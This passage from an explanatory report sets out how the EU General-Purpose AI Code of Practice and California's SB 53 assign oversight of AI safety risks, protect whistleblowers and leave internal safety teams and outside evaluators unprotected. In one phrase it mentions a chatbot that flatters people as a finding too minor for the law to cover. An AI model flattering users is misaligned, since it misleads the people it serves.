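The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models there, and its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The safety chapter requires signatories to assign clear responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring severe risks, and for checking that the whole process works. It calls for an internal audit function or an equivalent to do that checking.

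Boards and senior executives must also ensure that the people with these responsibilities have appropriate resources, and the chapter lists staff, money, information and computing power. Rules rarely mention computing power, and a regulator could use this one to ask why a team like Superalignment was getting so little. But the chapter doesn't set a minimum, and the company is the first to judge what is appropriate.

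The chapter treats several practices for preventing retaliation as signs of a healthy attitude to risk. A company should tell workers every year about its whistleblower policy, and it should not punish anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks from its models. Punishment includes not only dismissal but also quieter forms of pressure on safety staff, such as bad performance reviews and a hostile workplace.

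California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower but gives individuals rights they can enforce in court. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of the law itself, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company can't forbid these reports by contract or punish employees for making them.

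If a company punishes an employee for making a report, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports, send monthly updates to each person who uses it and inform their directors at least quarterly.

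SB 53's protection depends on who receives the report. It covers reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. METR is none of these. On the facts known so far, the law would probably not cover an OpenAI researcher who lost his job only for what he told METR, even if he was right about the danger. It also wouldn't cover METR's staff at Anthropic, because they aren't Anthropic's employees. Many findings are also too minor for the law to cover, such as a chatbot that flatters people or a test cut from three weeks to one.

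Neither the European code nor SB 53 protects a safety team's existence. A company that signed the code can break up a team as long as someone else takes over its responsibilities with adequate resources. Under SB 53, a company can't fire a tester for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, but it can cut the tester's budget for ordinary business reasons or move the whole team into a product group. An employee could challenge either change only by showing that it was punishment for a protected report, which is hard when the company reorganizes every few months.

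In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require evaluators inside the leading AI companies. This would address much of Gyges's complaint, since Anthropic could no longer end the arrangement at will. The law's value would still depend on who chose and paid the evaluators and how much they could publish. The law would also have to deal with timing. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one, and Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI would fit into neither.
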